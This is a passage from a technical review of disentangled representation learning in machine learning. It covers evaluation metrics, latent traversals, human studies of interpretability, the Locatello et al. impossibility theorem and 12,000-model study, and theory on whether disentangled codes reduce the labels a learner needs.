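|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (a, b) | exactly | 100% | 1 |
| Partly mixed: weights 0.87 and 0.5 | exactly | 100% | 0.5 |
| Evenly mixed: (u, v) as first defined | exactly | 50%, chance | 0 |

Something like the middle row may explain part of PCA's high score, and why Fil and colleagues found models that scored well but looked entangled.

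Some researchers had already separated the two properties when they designed their scores. DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, has a separate score for how well one can predict the factors. Ridgeway and Mozer, who proposed Modularity, paired it with explicitness, which measures how well a linear classifier can predict the factors.

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, showed the same problem with pictures. They took a model of the 3DShapes images in which one latent controlled the colour of the wall and another the colour of the floor, and rotated the two axes. The latents remained statistically independent, but moving along either one now changed both colours. They concluded that methods requiring only independent and informative latents cannot single out the readable solution, because rotated solutions meet the same requirements.

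To fix this, they added assumptions about what people find simple. They proposed that a readable latent usually changes one limited area of the picture, and that the change is perceptually simple. They measured simplicity by using an image-recognition network to add up how much the picture changes along a latent. In the example with the two colours, this total was lowest when the axes lined up with wall and floor. They built a score from this idea that needs no labels and tried it on 1,800 trained models. Its rank correlation with DCI Disentanglement was 0.44 over all the models, and 0.72 among those with more than four active latents. That is encouraging for anyone choosing a model without labels. But Zhu and colleagues checked the score against other scores that depend on the simulator's factors, so, as with those scores, it is unclear whether it tracks what people understand.

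They also gave an example with no single readable answer. A program can store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and brightness. People use both systems, and unsupervised training gives a model no information about which one somebody wants. If the simulator's factors are red, green and blue, a code based on hue, saturation and brightness would get a poor disentanglement score, although many people would find it just as readable, maybe more so.

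### Latent traversals as evidence

The other common evidence for interpretability was the latent traversal, which Chen and colleagues had used for InfoGAN. A traversal is closer to the ordinary meaning of "interpretable" than a classifier's accuracy is. It would also expose the mixed code above, because raising u would move a heart diagonally rather than sideways. However, a published traversal usually reflects several choices made by people who wanted the model to work.

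Researchers chose which rows of traversals to print. For photographs of house numbers, Chen and colleagues gave InfoGAN six codes and showed two of the factors it had learned. For chairs, they used a single continuous code but showed one traversal that rotates a chair and another that widens it. Higgins and colleagues later observed that InfoGAN's continuous code captures either rotation or width, so the two rows probably come from separate training runs, though a reader could easily take them for two latents of one model. The appendix of the β-VAE paper is more informative because it prints the traversals of all informative latents for chairs and celebrity faces, starting from many different pictures.

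Researchers also supply the names. The reader sees a row of faces already labeled "emotion" or "hair style", and it's then hard not to see that in the row. A stronger test would show several people the row without a label and check whether they choose similar names.

Another limitation is that a traversal shows what the decoder draws when a latent changes, whereas a later classifier uses the encoder. Even if raising the third latent enlarges a heart, that latent may still change when the encoder receives a heart of the same size in a new position. Higgins and colleagues also examined the encoder, plotting each latent's average response to every position, size and angle. Those plots are a useful complement, but averaging over sizes can hide that a latent responds to position differently in large and small shapes.

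### Interpretable for what purpose

At about the same time, critics of the wider field of interpretable machine learning were complaining about such claims. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He asked researchers to choose a definition and an objective, then show that the model meets it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, tied interpretability to what people can do with a model. They preferred tests in which people carry out a real task or a simplified version of it. They also allowed formal proxies without people, but thought these most suitable once human studies had validated the kind of model in question.

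By that standard, the disentanglement scores were unvalidated proxies for interpretability. How interpretable a latent is also depends on its use. Someone editing a portrait wants to know what moving a slider will do, while an auditor may want to know whether a latent reveals a person's sex. The same latent could work well for the editor and badly for the auditor.

*Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) gave an early definition of interpretability based on what a person could do with a representation. It listed "disentangled" and "interpretable" as separate goals, and called a representation interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the picture would alter the representation, and vice versa. Whitney expected the two goals to coincide for sights and sounds, because people are good at finding the structure behind them, but to diverge elsewhere. In his stock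 market example, the most independent factor behind share prices might be a mixture of public opinion, consumer confidence and the odds of an interest-rate rise. A model that represented this mixture with one latent would be well disentangled, but people would find three latents with familiar names easier to read.

Other authors used the two words as if they were one term. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, a survey of image-recognition networks, repeatedly wrote "interpretable/disentangled", while remarking that very few studies had discussed how to evaluate interpretability. In one method they described, people label objects, parts, materials and colours in test images, and a program checks whether a unit responds strongly in the regions with a given label. This ties the unit to something people have named, but doesn't show that they can use the unit for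 anything.

### Asking people to use the latents

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test with people in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work comparing disentanglement scores with people's understanding. In their task, a participant sees a generated picture, a target picture and one control for each latent, and moves the controls until the generated picture matches the target closely enough. Participants who know what the controls do, for example that one sets the size and another the horizontal position, can do this faster than those who have to rely on trial and error.

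For comparison, they also tried a task closer to reading a traversal in a paper. Participants saw a picture and judged whether one hidden latent was low, medium or high. The screen showed either traversals of that latent or groups of example pictures for each level to help them.

The researchers used dSprites, handwritten digits from MNIST and their own Sinelines dataset, in which each curve is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. On dSprites and Sinelines, they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose latents were the simulator's factors. The main experiment on these two datasets had 90 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 15 for each combination of task and dataset. Each participant tried all three models. Another 105 participants worked with the digits, 15 per model. The researchers also listened to 13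 students thinking aloud, 3 in a pilot on the synthetic data and 10 on the digits.

This table shows the average share of reconstruction problems that the online participants solved, for models with five continuous latents or a similarly small code. The DCI score can be computed only where the true factors are known.

| Dataset | Model | DCI Disentanglement | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
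| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% |
| Digits | Autoencoder | unavailable | 38% |
| Digits | VAE | unavailable | 40% |
| Digits | InfoGAN | unavailable | 51% |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | unavailable | 62% |
| Digits | β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | unavailable | 73% |

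On the synthetic data, the models ranked in the order that the disentanglement scores predict. The gap between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE's place in the middle was less certain. These results are the best evidence here that the scores are related to human understanding, but three models per dataset, two of them at the extremes, cannot show how much a modest rise in score would improve understanding. Even with perfectly disentangled latents, participants failed to solve a quarter of the dSprites problems.

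The students' comments support the view that understanding made the difference. One student named all five controls of the ground-truth dSprites model on the first problem, but found that two of the VAE's controls moved the shape "in the diagonal way". This is almost the sum-and-difference code from the example above, but the movement was also nonlinear. The student could describe it but found it confusing, and resorted to trying things at random.

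When participants didn't understand a model, many moved one slider at a time and watched whether the displayed match went up. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. Because people can sometimes solve a problem without understanding the latents, the share of problems solved is an imperfect measure of interpretability. Ross and colleagues considered whether the supposedly interpretable models were just easier to search this way, since some could produce a smaller range of pictures. They thought this might play a part, but it doesn't explain all the results. The model trained with digit labels could reproduce a wider range of digits than the plain β-TCVAE, yet people still did better with it.

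The task based on single latents was a much worse test. It showed no significant differences between the models, and on Sinelines, participants who saw example pictures answered correctly more often for the autoencoder (81%) than for the ground-truth model (65%). Some of the autoencoder's examples were so alike that anyone could match them by eye. Some questions about the true factors were almost impossible to answer, because a rotation near zero looks the same as one near a full turn. Participants also struggled to read horizontal position from a traversal, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but had almost no trouble with vertical position. A printed traversal is rather weak evidence either way if people can answer such questions well for an entangled model and badly for a perfectly disentangled one.

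The results for digits are more relevant to ordinary practice, because there are no true factors to copy. The model that people handled best had learned from digit labels. All ten students commented in some way on being able to choose the number directly, so much of the model's advantage may come from a control whose meaning people had supplied. The β-TCVAE, which had no labels, came next. Participants solved fewer problems with InfoGAN, whose paper has "interpretable" in its title, and its results were closer to those of the ordinary autoencoder. Ross and colleagues concluded that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. The ranking is consistent with that, but the sharpest contrasts were between the autoencoder and the model with labels, so the case for purely unsupervised disentangling is weaker.

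The students could also name the controls. For the model with labels, four of them independently called the same control "number", "digit" or "class". For one latent of the β-TCVAE, their names included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1". Every student could name at least one latent of these two models, while on average only 20% could name any given latent of the autoencoder. This was a small test of how people interpret latents without captions, a test that traversals in papers lack. It suggests that observers can each find a latent meaningful but disagree about what it means.

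In the digit experiment, the researchers kept only participants who solved at least one of seven problems. With ten continuous latents, this retained 88% of people for the model with labels and 42% for the autoencoder, so the reported averages probably understate the gap. The experiment also lacked a copy of the ground-truth model with its latents evenly mixed. Because that copy would produce exactly the same pictures, comparing it with the original would show how much alignment alone helps. Comparing the autoencoder with the ground truth can't show this, because the two differ in many other ways.

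### Later studies with people

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) tested the controls themselves by asking 138 people to reproduce faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, with one to ten sliders. Each person used plain sliders for half the tasks and, for the other half, sliders with a strip of five preview pictures, in effect a small traversal that updated as the face changed. The sliders followed directions found by PCA on the generator's internal representation, so the study did not compare more and less disentangled models.

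The previews made people's actions more purposeful. People made fewer moves and overshot the target less often, but there was no evidence that they finished faster or more accurately. Dang and colleagues also found that the previews were not always enough for people to understand what a slider did. When people were asked how to improve the interface, 35% of those who answered wanted labels on the sliders.

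Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19% and cut the odds of a better interpretability rating by about a third. Dang and colleagues recommended showing three to five sliders at once, but noted that more might be feasible if the directions were easier to interpret. None of the disentanglement scores penalizes a model for this added difficulty, so a code with fifty perfectly separated latents can score as well as one with five, even though a person may find it much harder to use.

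*GANravel* (2023) has people do the disentangling themselves. Participants adjusted directions in an image generator until each one changed only what they wanted, then rated how well they had succeeded. According to the paper, they separated the directions successfully in all the tasks. The user's purpose decides what counts as a factor, which comes closer to the demand for a defined use than a simulator's list of variables does. But a direction that suits the person who adjusted it may still confuse other people.

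*LatentGandr* (2026) compared a new way of exploring a generator with the sliders from GANSlider. People reproduced target images about as accurately with either, but the new tool took more interactions and time. In one case, the image that was numerically further from the target looked closer to it. Eight of the ten students in the digit study had made a similar complaint about how that study measured the match between images. Reconstruction tasks therefore have their own weakness, because their results depend on the formula chosen to measure that match.

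Another 2026 paper, *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, applies disentanglement to models that link images with text, and includes three small surveys. In one, 23 people compared pairs of concept-based explanations for the same image. In the others, 22 people picked the relevant concepts from a list of six, and 21 rated how well descriptions reflected an image. The surveys measured whether the concepts suited the image. Whitney's definition requires that a person can predict what the model would do if a concept changed, and someone could approve of every concept without being able to do that.

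Some researchers have automated the naming of latents. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) says that assigning latents to factors by hand is slow and may worsen results. In one of its two automatic methods, a program swaps some latents between two samples, decodes the results and uses a pretrained model to identify which factor changed. This makes it practical to evaluate models in which a factor such as age or hair colour spans several latents. But the procedure starts from a labelled dataset, so it can only find factors that people have already named.

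## What the study of 12,000 models found

Once several disentanglement scores existed, researchers could compare methods on a large scale. Locatello and colleagues did so in a study posted in November 2018, which combines a mathematical proof with experiments on more than 12,000 trained models. It won the best paper award at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (MPI for Intelligent Systems, 2019). In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) recalled that the proof came first. The group then wanted to find out which inductive bias made disentangling possible anyway, and hoped to use the answer to build a better method rather than to discredit disentangling.

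### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that d factors, with d at least 2, vary independently, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i)$. Locatello and colleagues proved that there are then infinitely many functions f that turn these factors into another list of d numbers and satisfy

$$P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\ \text{ for all } i,j \text{ and almost every } u.$$

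The equation on the left means that the new numbers have the same distribution as the factors, so they are also independent. The condition on the right means that a small change in any one factor changes all the new numbers, so the new numbers are completely entangled with the factors. Each f is also one-to-one, so it loses no information.

The proof shows how to build f. In our example, the white heart sits 0.8 of the way across the picture and 0.2 of the way up, and we assume each coordinate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

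1. For each factor, find the share of its distribution that lies below the current value. Here the shares are simply 0.8 and 0.2.
2. Find the points on a standard bell curve with the same shares below them, which are 0.84 and −0.84.
3. Rotate or reflect this pair so that its coordinates mix. Taking the sum and the difference and dividing both by √2 gives 0 and 1.19.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which gives 0.50 and 0.88.

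If the heart moves right to 0.9, the new code goes from (0.50, 0.88) to (0.62, 0.93), so both numbers change even though only one factor changed. Yet across all the pictures, the two new numbers are still independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Step 3 is the rotation that leaves a Gaussian unchanged. The other steps extend the method to any independent factors with a density, including uniform ones, whose distribution a plain rotation would visibly distort. Switching to a prior that isn't symmetric under rotation therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

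To see why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter, imagine two programs that draw hearts. One picks two numbers at random and uses them as the horizontal and vertical position. The other picks two numbers from the same distribution, treats them as the mixed code, converts them back with the inverse of f and draws the heart there. Both programs produce every picture with the same probability:

$$P(x)=\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz=\int p(x|\hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z, \qquad \hat z=f(z).$$

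A learner that receives only pictures cannot determine which program made them. If it returns the horizontal and vertical position, its code is disentangled with respect to the first program's factors but entangled with respect to the second's. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem remains even with infinite data.

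Locatello and colleagues called the result "perhaps unsurprisingly" true, because Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown in 1999 that nonlinear independent component analysis has many solutions that fit equally well. They added an explicit construction in which these solutions are completely entangled with each other, so any method must get at least one of them wrong.

### What the theorem leaves open

Most people would find the second program contrived, because nobody draws a heart by first picking a mixture of its coordinates. Preferring the simpler program is an assumption about the world, and the theorem covers learners that make no such assumption. Locatello and colleagues stressed that the model needs a bias towards certain solutions, and that the data have to be of a kind for which those solutions match the true factors.

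Linear independent component analysis meets both requirements. It assumes that the observations are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources, and when that is true, it can recover the sources. VAEs have a less explicit bias. The DeepMind paper *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) uses the analysis by Rolínek and colleagues to explain why VAEs often disentangle despite the theorem. Factors usually differ in how strongly they affect the reconstruction, so a VAE can settle on the same code each time it is trained on a given dataset, but people wouldn't necessarily pick the same directions.

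Duan and colleagues also assumed that several plausible processes could have produced the same data, for example one that stores colour as a single factor and another that stores hue and saturation separately. They counted a model as disentangled if it recovered any one of these processes. This is a fairer standard than matching one simulator's variables, but the theorem still applies, because nobody can tell from the pictures alone that the program with mixed coordinates is implausible.

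The other option is to supply some information about the factors, through labels or weaker supervision. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey, treats the penalties in β-VAE and its successors as inductive biases that explain these models' partial success, and suggests that supervision may work better.

The theorem has no bearing on whether disentangled codes are useful. It concerns only whether a learner can find them without help.

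### The design of the experiment

The experiments tested how well the biases in existing methods work in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained every combination of the following:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method (6) | β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II |
| Strength of the penalty (6 per method) | for β-VAE, β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 |
| Dataset (7) | dSprites, Color-dSprites, Noisy-dSprites, Scream-dSprites, 3DShapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB |
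| Random seed (50) | the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights |

The study trained 12,600 models, which took the equivalent of about two and a half years on one graphics processor. One of the methods, AnnealedVAE, is a version of β-VAE by Burgess and colleagues that slowly raises the amount of information the latents may carry. One of the datasets, Scream-dSprites, uses patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as backgrounds and draws each shape by inverting the colours of the pixels it covers. The researchers scored the models on six metrics: the β-VAE metric, FactorVAE, MIG, DCI Disentanglement, SAP and Modularity.

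All models had the same network architecture, optimizer and number of latents (ten), so these could not explain differences between methods. The researchers also chose the penalty strengths in advance and added none after seeing the results. This guarded against selective tuning, but they acknowledged that some methods might have done better with other strengths.

### What determined the scores

All six methods are meant to encourage independent latents. With a stronger penalty, values sampled from the encoder's bell curves were generally less correlated. But the means of those curves, which later tasks usually use, generally became more correlated. The clear exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

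To find out what drove the disentanglement scores, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted them from the choice of method. On average this explained 37% of the variance. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. The averages hide large differences between datasets. Averaging the paper's detailed results over the six scores gives the following:

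| Dataset | Explained by method | By method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| 3DShapes | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |

On Noisy-dSprites, two thirds of the variation came from a number unrelated to the method's design. On SmallNORB, the method mattered most. The high figure for Scream-dSprites may partly reflect AnnealedVAE's poor performance there, since one failing method is enough to make the choice of method look important.

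Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the choice of method. Together they account for 63% of the variance, but the seed alone (41%) is only slightly ahead of the method (37%), and adding the penalty strength contributes the other 22 points. The overlap between the methods' results is a stronger argument against them. No method was consistently best, and a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. A researcher who reported the best of a few runs could therefore easily have credited a new penalty with an improvement that came from luck.

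### Choosing a model without labels

Variation between runs would matter little if researchers could identify the good runs. The disentanglement scores can identify them, but computing them requires the true factors, and anyone who has those could use them in training. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a model without labels from the dataset in question.

The researchers first checked quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the full training objective. Some of these correlated with some of the scores, but there was no reliable pattern. They also found no rule of thumb for penalty strength that held across methods and datasets.

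The remaining idea was to tune on a dataset with known factors, such as dSprites, and reuse the best setting elsewhere. To test this, the researchers picked a seed, a score and a dataset at random and found the method and strength that did best there. They then compared that setting, under a newly drawn seed, with a randomly chosen model. Over 10,000 trials, the chosen setting did at least as well in the following shares of cases:

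| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Because ties counted as successes, guessing would give 50% or slightly more. The 80.7% figure shows that good settings exist, but it applies to someone who already has labels for the dataset. For someone moving to a new dataset, the figure is 59.3%, and even that assumes that the score used for tuning also measures what they want. If it doesn't, choosing carefully is little better than picking a model at random. Even someone who knew the best setting would still have to find out which of its fifty runs had gone well.

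A few months later, Duan and colleagues proposed a solution called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking. They assumed that disentangled models trained on the same data resemble one another, while each entangled model mixes the factors in its own way. Their method trains several models with the same settings but different seeds and compares the latents of each pair. A model ranks highly if each of its informative latents closely matches just one latent in each of the other models, regardless of the latents' order and sign. On 5,400 models, the ranking performed about as well as scores that use the true factors.

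This weakens the conclusion that nobody can identify good models without labels, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method depends on the biases of VAEs. Duan and colleagues cautioned that their assumption may not hold for other kinds of model. Runs can also agree with each other without separating the factors that people would. If every run merged age and sex in one latent, as a β-VAE did on celebrity photographs, the runs would match and the model could rank highly. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used the ranking to choose its settings but still called unsupervised model selection "notoriously difficult".

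### The test of learning from few labels

Locatello and colleagues then tested the claim that disentangled codes reduce the need for labelled examples. They used the simplest task available, predicting the value of each true factor from the latents. They trained two kinds of classifier on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples and averaged the accuracy over the factors.

Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of all the latents, so it can handle a rotated code about as easily as an aligned one. Gradient boosted trees add up many small decision trees, and each split in a tree compares a single latent with a threshold. If one latent stores the heart's horizontal position, a tree needs only one split to tell whether the heart is in the right half of the picture. If the latents mix horizontal and vertical position, the tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits.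 So if alignment reduces the number of labels needed for either classifier, it should do so for the trees.

On dSprites and its variants, and to some degree on 3DShapes, models with higher scores gave higher accuracy, for every score except Modularity. On other datasets, such as Cars3D, the relation was weak or absent. Even where it appeared, the researchers were unsure how to interpret it, because some scores may partly measure informativeness. A code that has lost the heart's rotation is bad for predicting rotation, however well it separates the other factors, and it may also get a lower disentanglement score. DCI Disentanglement is especially hard to separate from the task, because computing it in this study meant fitting boosted trees to predict the factors from the latents, which the task also required.

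For the question about labels, the researchers defined a measure of statistical efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{accuracy with 100 labelled examples}}{\text{accuracy with 10,000 labelled examples}}$$

Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The main exception was 3DShapes with boosted trees, where models with higher DCI Disentanglement and MIG scores were more efficient. The same pattern appeared more weakly on Cars3D.

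Dividing by the final accuracy has a purpose. It asks how much of what a classifier can eventually learn from a code it learns early on, so that a code doesn't win just by containing more information. But the ratio can also reward a code for being bad:

| Code | Accuracy with 100 labels | Accuracy with 10,000 labels | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |
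| C | 60% | 95% | 0.63 |

The ratio ranks B and C correctly, since both end at the same accuracy and B reaches a useful level sooner. But A gets a perfect efficiency score because more labels don't improve it at all, even though B is the better choice with either 100 or 10,000 labels. If sample efficiency means how few labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, say 80%, then B needs 100 and A may never get there.

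Some AnnealedVAE models in the study had high efficiency on Scream-dSprites. The researchers explained that these models performed so badly that their accuracy was similar with 100 and 10,000 labels. They also noted that their efficiency measure, the ratio of these two accuracies, differs from the usual definition of sample complexity in learning theory.

The plain accuracies look more favorable to disentanglement. When the researchers sorted models into three groups by DCI Disentanglement or MIG, the groups with higher scores tended to do better with 100 labels and boosted trees. Locatello repeated this in his thesis, writing that it was often the case. This comparison matters to someone with few labels, but it doesn't show whether the better codes were easier to learn from or simply contained more information about the factors. Separating the two would require comparing models that end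 at the same accuracy, like B and C.

### Which promises the study affected

The result about labels also depends on which models the study compared. Locatello and colleagues warned that their models had failed to disentangle reliably, and that semi-supervised or fully supervised models might lead to a different result. If few codes come close to one latent per factor, comparing them provides little evidence about codes that do. The researchers also listed limitations of their data, which consisted only of images, mostly synthetic, with few factors, all independent and uniformly distributed.

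The study did not test transfer, because it trained and evaluated classifiers on samples from the same known distribution. The researchers also did not examine interpretability or fairness, and they said so. Their summaries could still suggest that the findings were broader. In *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a post on Google's research blog, Bachem (2019) wrote that the group could not validate the assumption that disentanglement is useful for downstream tasks, and gave learning with fewer labels as an example. The group had tested only that benefit, on one kind of task, and failing to validate the assumption did not refute it.

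The study cast most doubt on an assumption behind all four promises, that existing methods could reliably produce disentangled codes from unlabelled data. The theorem and the experiments both count against this assumption. A claim such as "if a code is disentangled, it will be fairer" could still be true, but it is of less practical use to people who can neither count on getting such a code nor recognise one. The promise about labels also lost some credibility, though on weaker evidence. The remaining promises were still untested.

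The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), expanded the study to more than 14,000 models. It added MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of a robot arm, and a seventh measure, the Interventional Robustness Score. The model selection results were much the same. Reusing settings succeeded in 81.9% of trials with the same score and dataset, and in 52.7% when both changed. The text repeats the earlier figures of 37% and 59% for explained variance, but the averages from its enlarged table are about 43% and 64%, mostly because the choice of method explains so much of the variance in the new score.

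The researchers wrote more favourably about the usefulness of disentanglement in the 2020 journal version than in 2019, although their efficiency results had not improved. In the abstract, they changed the claim that increased disentanglement "does not seem to lead to" a lower need for labelled examples to "does not seem to necessarily lead to". In 2019 they also wrote that they knew of no earlier work that compellingly showed disentangled representations to be useful. In the journal version they instead cited "compelling evidence" that some notions of disentanglement are useful, from experiments on fairness and abstract visual reasoning that members of the same group had helped conduct. They now argued that disentanglement concerns how a code stores information, so it should help more with tasks that rely on that structure than with simply predicting the factors.

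The qualification "some notions" matters because the journal version also shows that the scores measure different things. Unlike DCI Disentanglement, MIG and SAP don't penalise a latent that carries several factors. The researchers compared two models of 3DShapes whose traversals looked about equally disentangled. One had the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI score (0.77 against 0.94). According to Locatello and colleagues, the benefits for fairness and reasoning were specific to certain notions, such as those behind DCI Disentanglement and the FactorVAE score. A model chosen for its high MIG might not have those benefits.

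## Learning from fewer labelled examples

Locatello and colleagues found that disentangled representations did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed. Bengio's 2013 argument for expecting a reduction was that the learner only has to find the few latents a task depends on.

This argument depends on two conditions that later versions of the promise mostly left out. The task must depend on few factors, because otherwise there is little to ignore. The learner must also benefit from ignoring latents, and many standard learners don't.

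### How much a learner gains by ignoring inputs

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out what ignoring irrelevant inputs is worth. He compared two forms of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of n inputs, or features. They differ in the penalty that keeps the weights θ small:

$$\text{L1:}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_i| \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i^2$$

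Under the L2 penalty, a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty, so useless features tend to keep small weights. Under the L1 penalty, shrinking a small weight reduces the penalty as much as shrinking a large one by the same amount. This pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the learner drops the features they belong to.

Ng proved that if r of the n features are enough to predict well, the L1 learner comes close to the best predictor that uses only r features. The number of examples it needs grows as log n times a polynomial in r and a few other quantities, such as the required accuracy. Going from 10 features to 1,000 only triples log n.

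Ng called the L2 learner rotationally invariant, meaning that its prediction stays the same if all the training inputs and the test input are rotated in the same way. This is because the weights can rotate with the inputs without changing the weighted sums or the sum of squared weights. However, rotation can change the sum of the weights' absolute values, which the L1 penalty uses. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Their squares still add up to 1, but their absolute values now add up to about 1.41, so the L1 penalty favours the original axes.

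Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant learner, there is at least one problem that looks easy but requires a number of examples at least proportional to n, the number of features. In this problem, the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds a threshold. But the learner treats the first feature's axis like any other direction in n-dimensional space, so it needs enough examples to rule out the other directions. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by 100.

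That is a worst case, but the difference was also large in Ng's simulations. With 100 training examples and only one relevant feature out of 1,000, the L1 learner still had very low error, while the L2 learner's error approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

By definition, a rotationally invariant learner does equally well with a disentangled code and with any rotated copy of it, whatever the task and however many labels there are. Ng's list of these learners includes logistic regression without a penalty, support vector machines with most kernels, and multilayer neural networks trained by backpropagation, if their starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. The list does not include logistic regression with an L1 penalty, naive Bayes, or decision trees that split on one feature at a time. Giving each factor its own latent, instead of a rotated mixture,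 can therefore save labels only for learners that favour single latents. By Bengio's argument, these learners should gain most on tasks that use few factors.

This fits the main exception to the 2019 study's negative finding, which involved boosted trees. The small size of the codes may also have mattered. The models in that study had only ten latents, so a learner can't save many labelled examples by ignoring nine of them.

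But the conclusion applies only to rotations. An encoder can also mix factors nonlinearly, and then even a rotationally invariant learner may need more labels, because it has to learn a curved boundary instead of a straight one. A model that undoes this mixing could reduce the number of labels almost any learner needs, even if its latents didn't line up with the factors.

### Sparse tasks

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, including Bengio, worked this argument out for learned representations in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022). They kept the assumption from Bengio's 2012 review that each task depends on its own small subset of the factors, and called such tasks sparse.

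The codes compared were all linearly equivalent to the true factors f(x), meaning their latents equal Lf(x) for some invertible matrix L. A code is disentangled if L only reorders and rescales the factors, and linearly entangled otherwise.

Suppose the ideal predictor applies the weights W to the true factors. On the learned code, the weights WL⁻¹ give the same output:

$$WL^{-1}\cdot Lf(x)=Wf(x)$$

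Lachapelle and colleagues proved that a learner that seeks the best fit without a penalty makes the same predictions from a disentangled code as from any invertible linear mixture of it, provided that the best fit is unique. Disentangling such a mixture therefore doesn't help this learner. Ng's invariance result covers only rotations.

The result changes if the predictor may use only as many latents as the task has relevant factors. This limit reduces overfitting with either code, because it leaves fewer predictors to choose from. The ideal predictor stays within the limit when the code is disentangled, but usually exceeds it when the code is entangled, because WL⁻¹ then tends to have many more nonzero weights than W.

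Mixing the factors across latents can make prediction much harder when labelled examples are few. If the data have 100 independent factors with equal variance and the task is to predict one of them, a predictor needs only one latent from the disentangled code. If a rotation spreads each factor evenly over all 100 latents, each latent explains 1% of the variance in the target factor, and a predictor limited to five latents can explain only 5%. A predictor that used all 100 could explain all the variance, but it would need enough examples to estimate 100 weights.

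Lachapelle and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation, using linear regression with an L1 or an L2 penalty on both kinds of code. The L1 learner with the disentangled code did significantly better than the others only when the task used 5% of the factors and examples were very scarce. With more examples, all four combinations performed about equally well. The result is good evidence for Bengio's mechanism, because the two codes contained exactly the same information. But the researchers built the task to satisfy the assumption, so the simulation can't show how often real tasks are sparse.

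They also proved a result in the opposite direction. Suppose a network learns one code for a very large number of sparse tasks, and each task's predictor may use no more latents than the task has relevant factors. Under certain conditions, a code that fits all the tasks must be disentangled. The tasks must be varied enough that, for each factor, the tasks that don't need it together use all the other factors. The weights on the factors within tasks must vary too. In one counterexample with three factors, each task is the sum of two of them, and every predictor still needs only two latents even when the code thoroughly mixes the factors. Unlike most of the work on VAEs, the theorem doesn't require the factors to be independent. It also doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem of 2019, because the network learns from labels.

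On tasks made from 3DShapes, where each label was a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise, the method recovered the factors well for some penalty strengths, even when the factors were strongly correlated. A rival method based on ICA did much worse under strong correlation. But the paper does not give a way to choose the penalty strength without knowing the factors.

They then tried sparse predictors on miniImageNet, a set of photographs for testing how well classifiers learn from very few examples, here at most 25 per task. The sparse predictors were about as accurate as ordinary ones while using only part of the code. Since accuracy did not rise, this is weak support for the promise of learning from fewer labels. The researchers also couldn't check whether the code was disentangled, because the true factors behind the photographs are unknown.

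### Faster learning on reasoning puzzles

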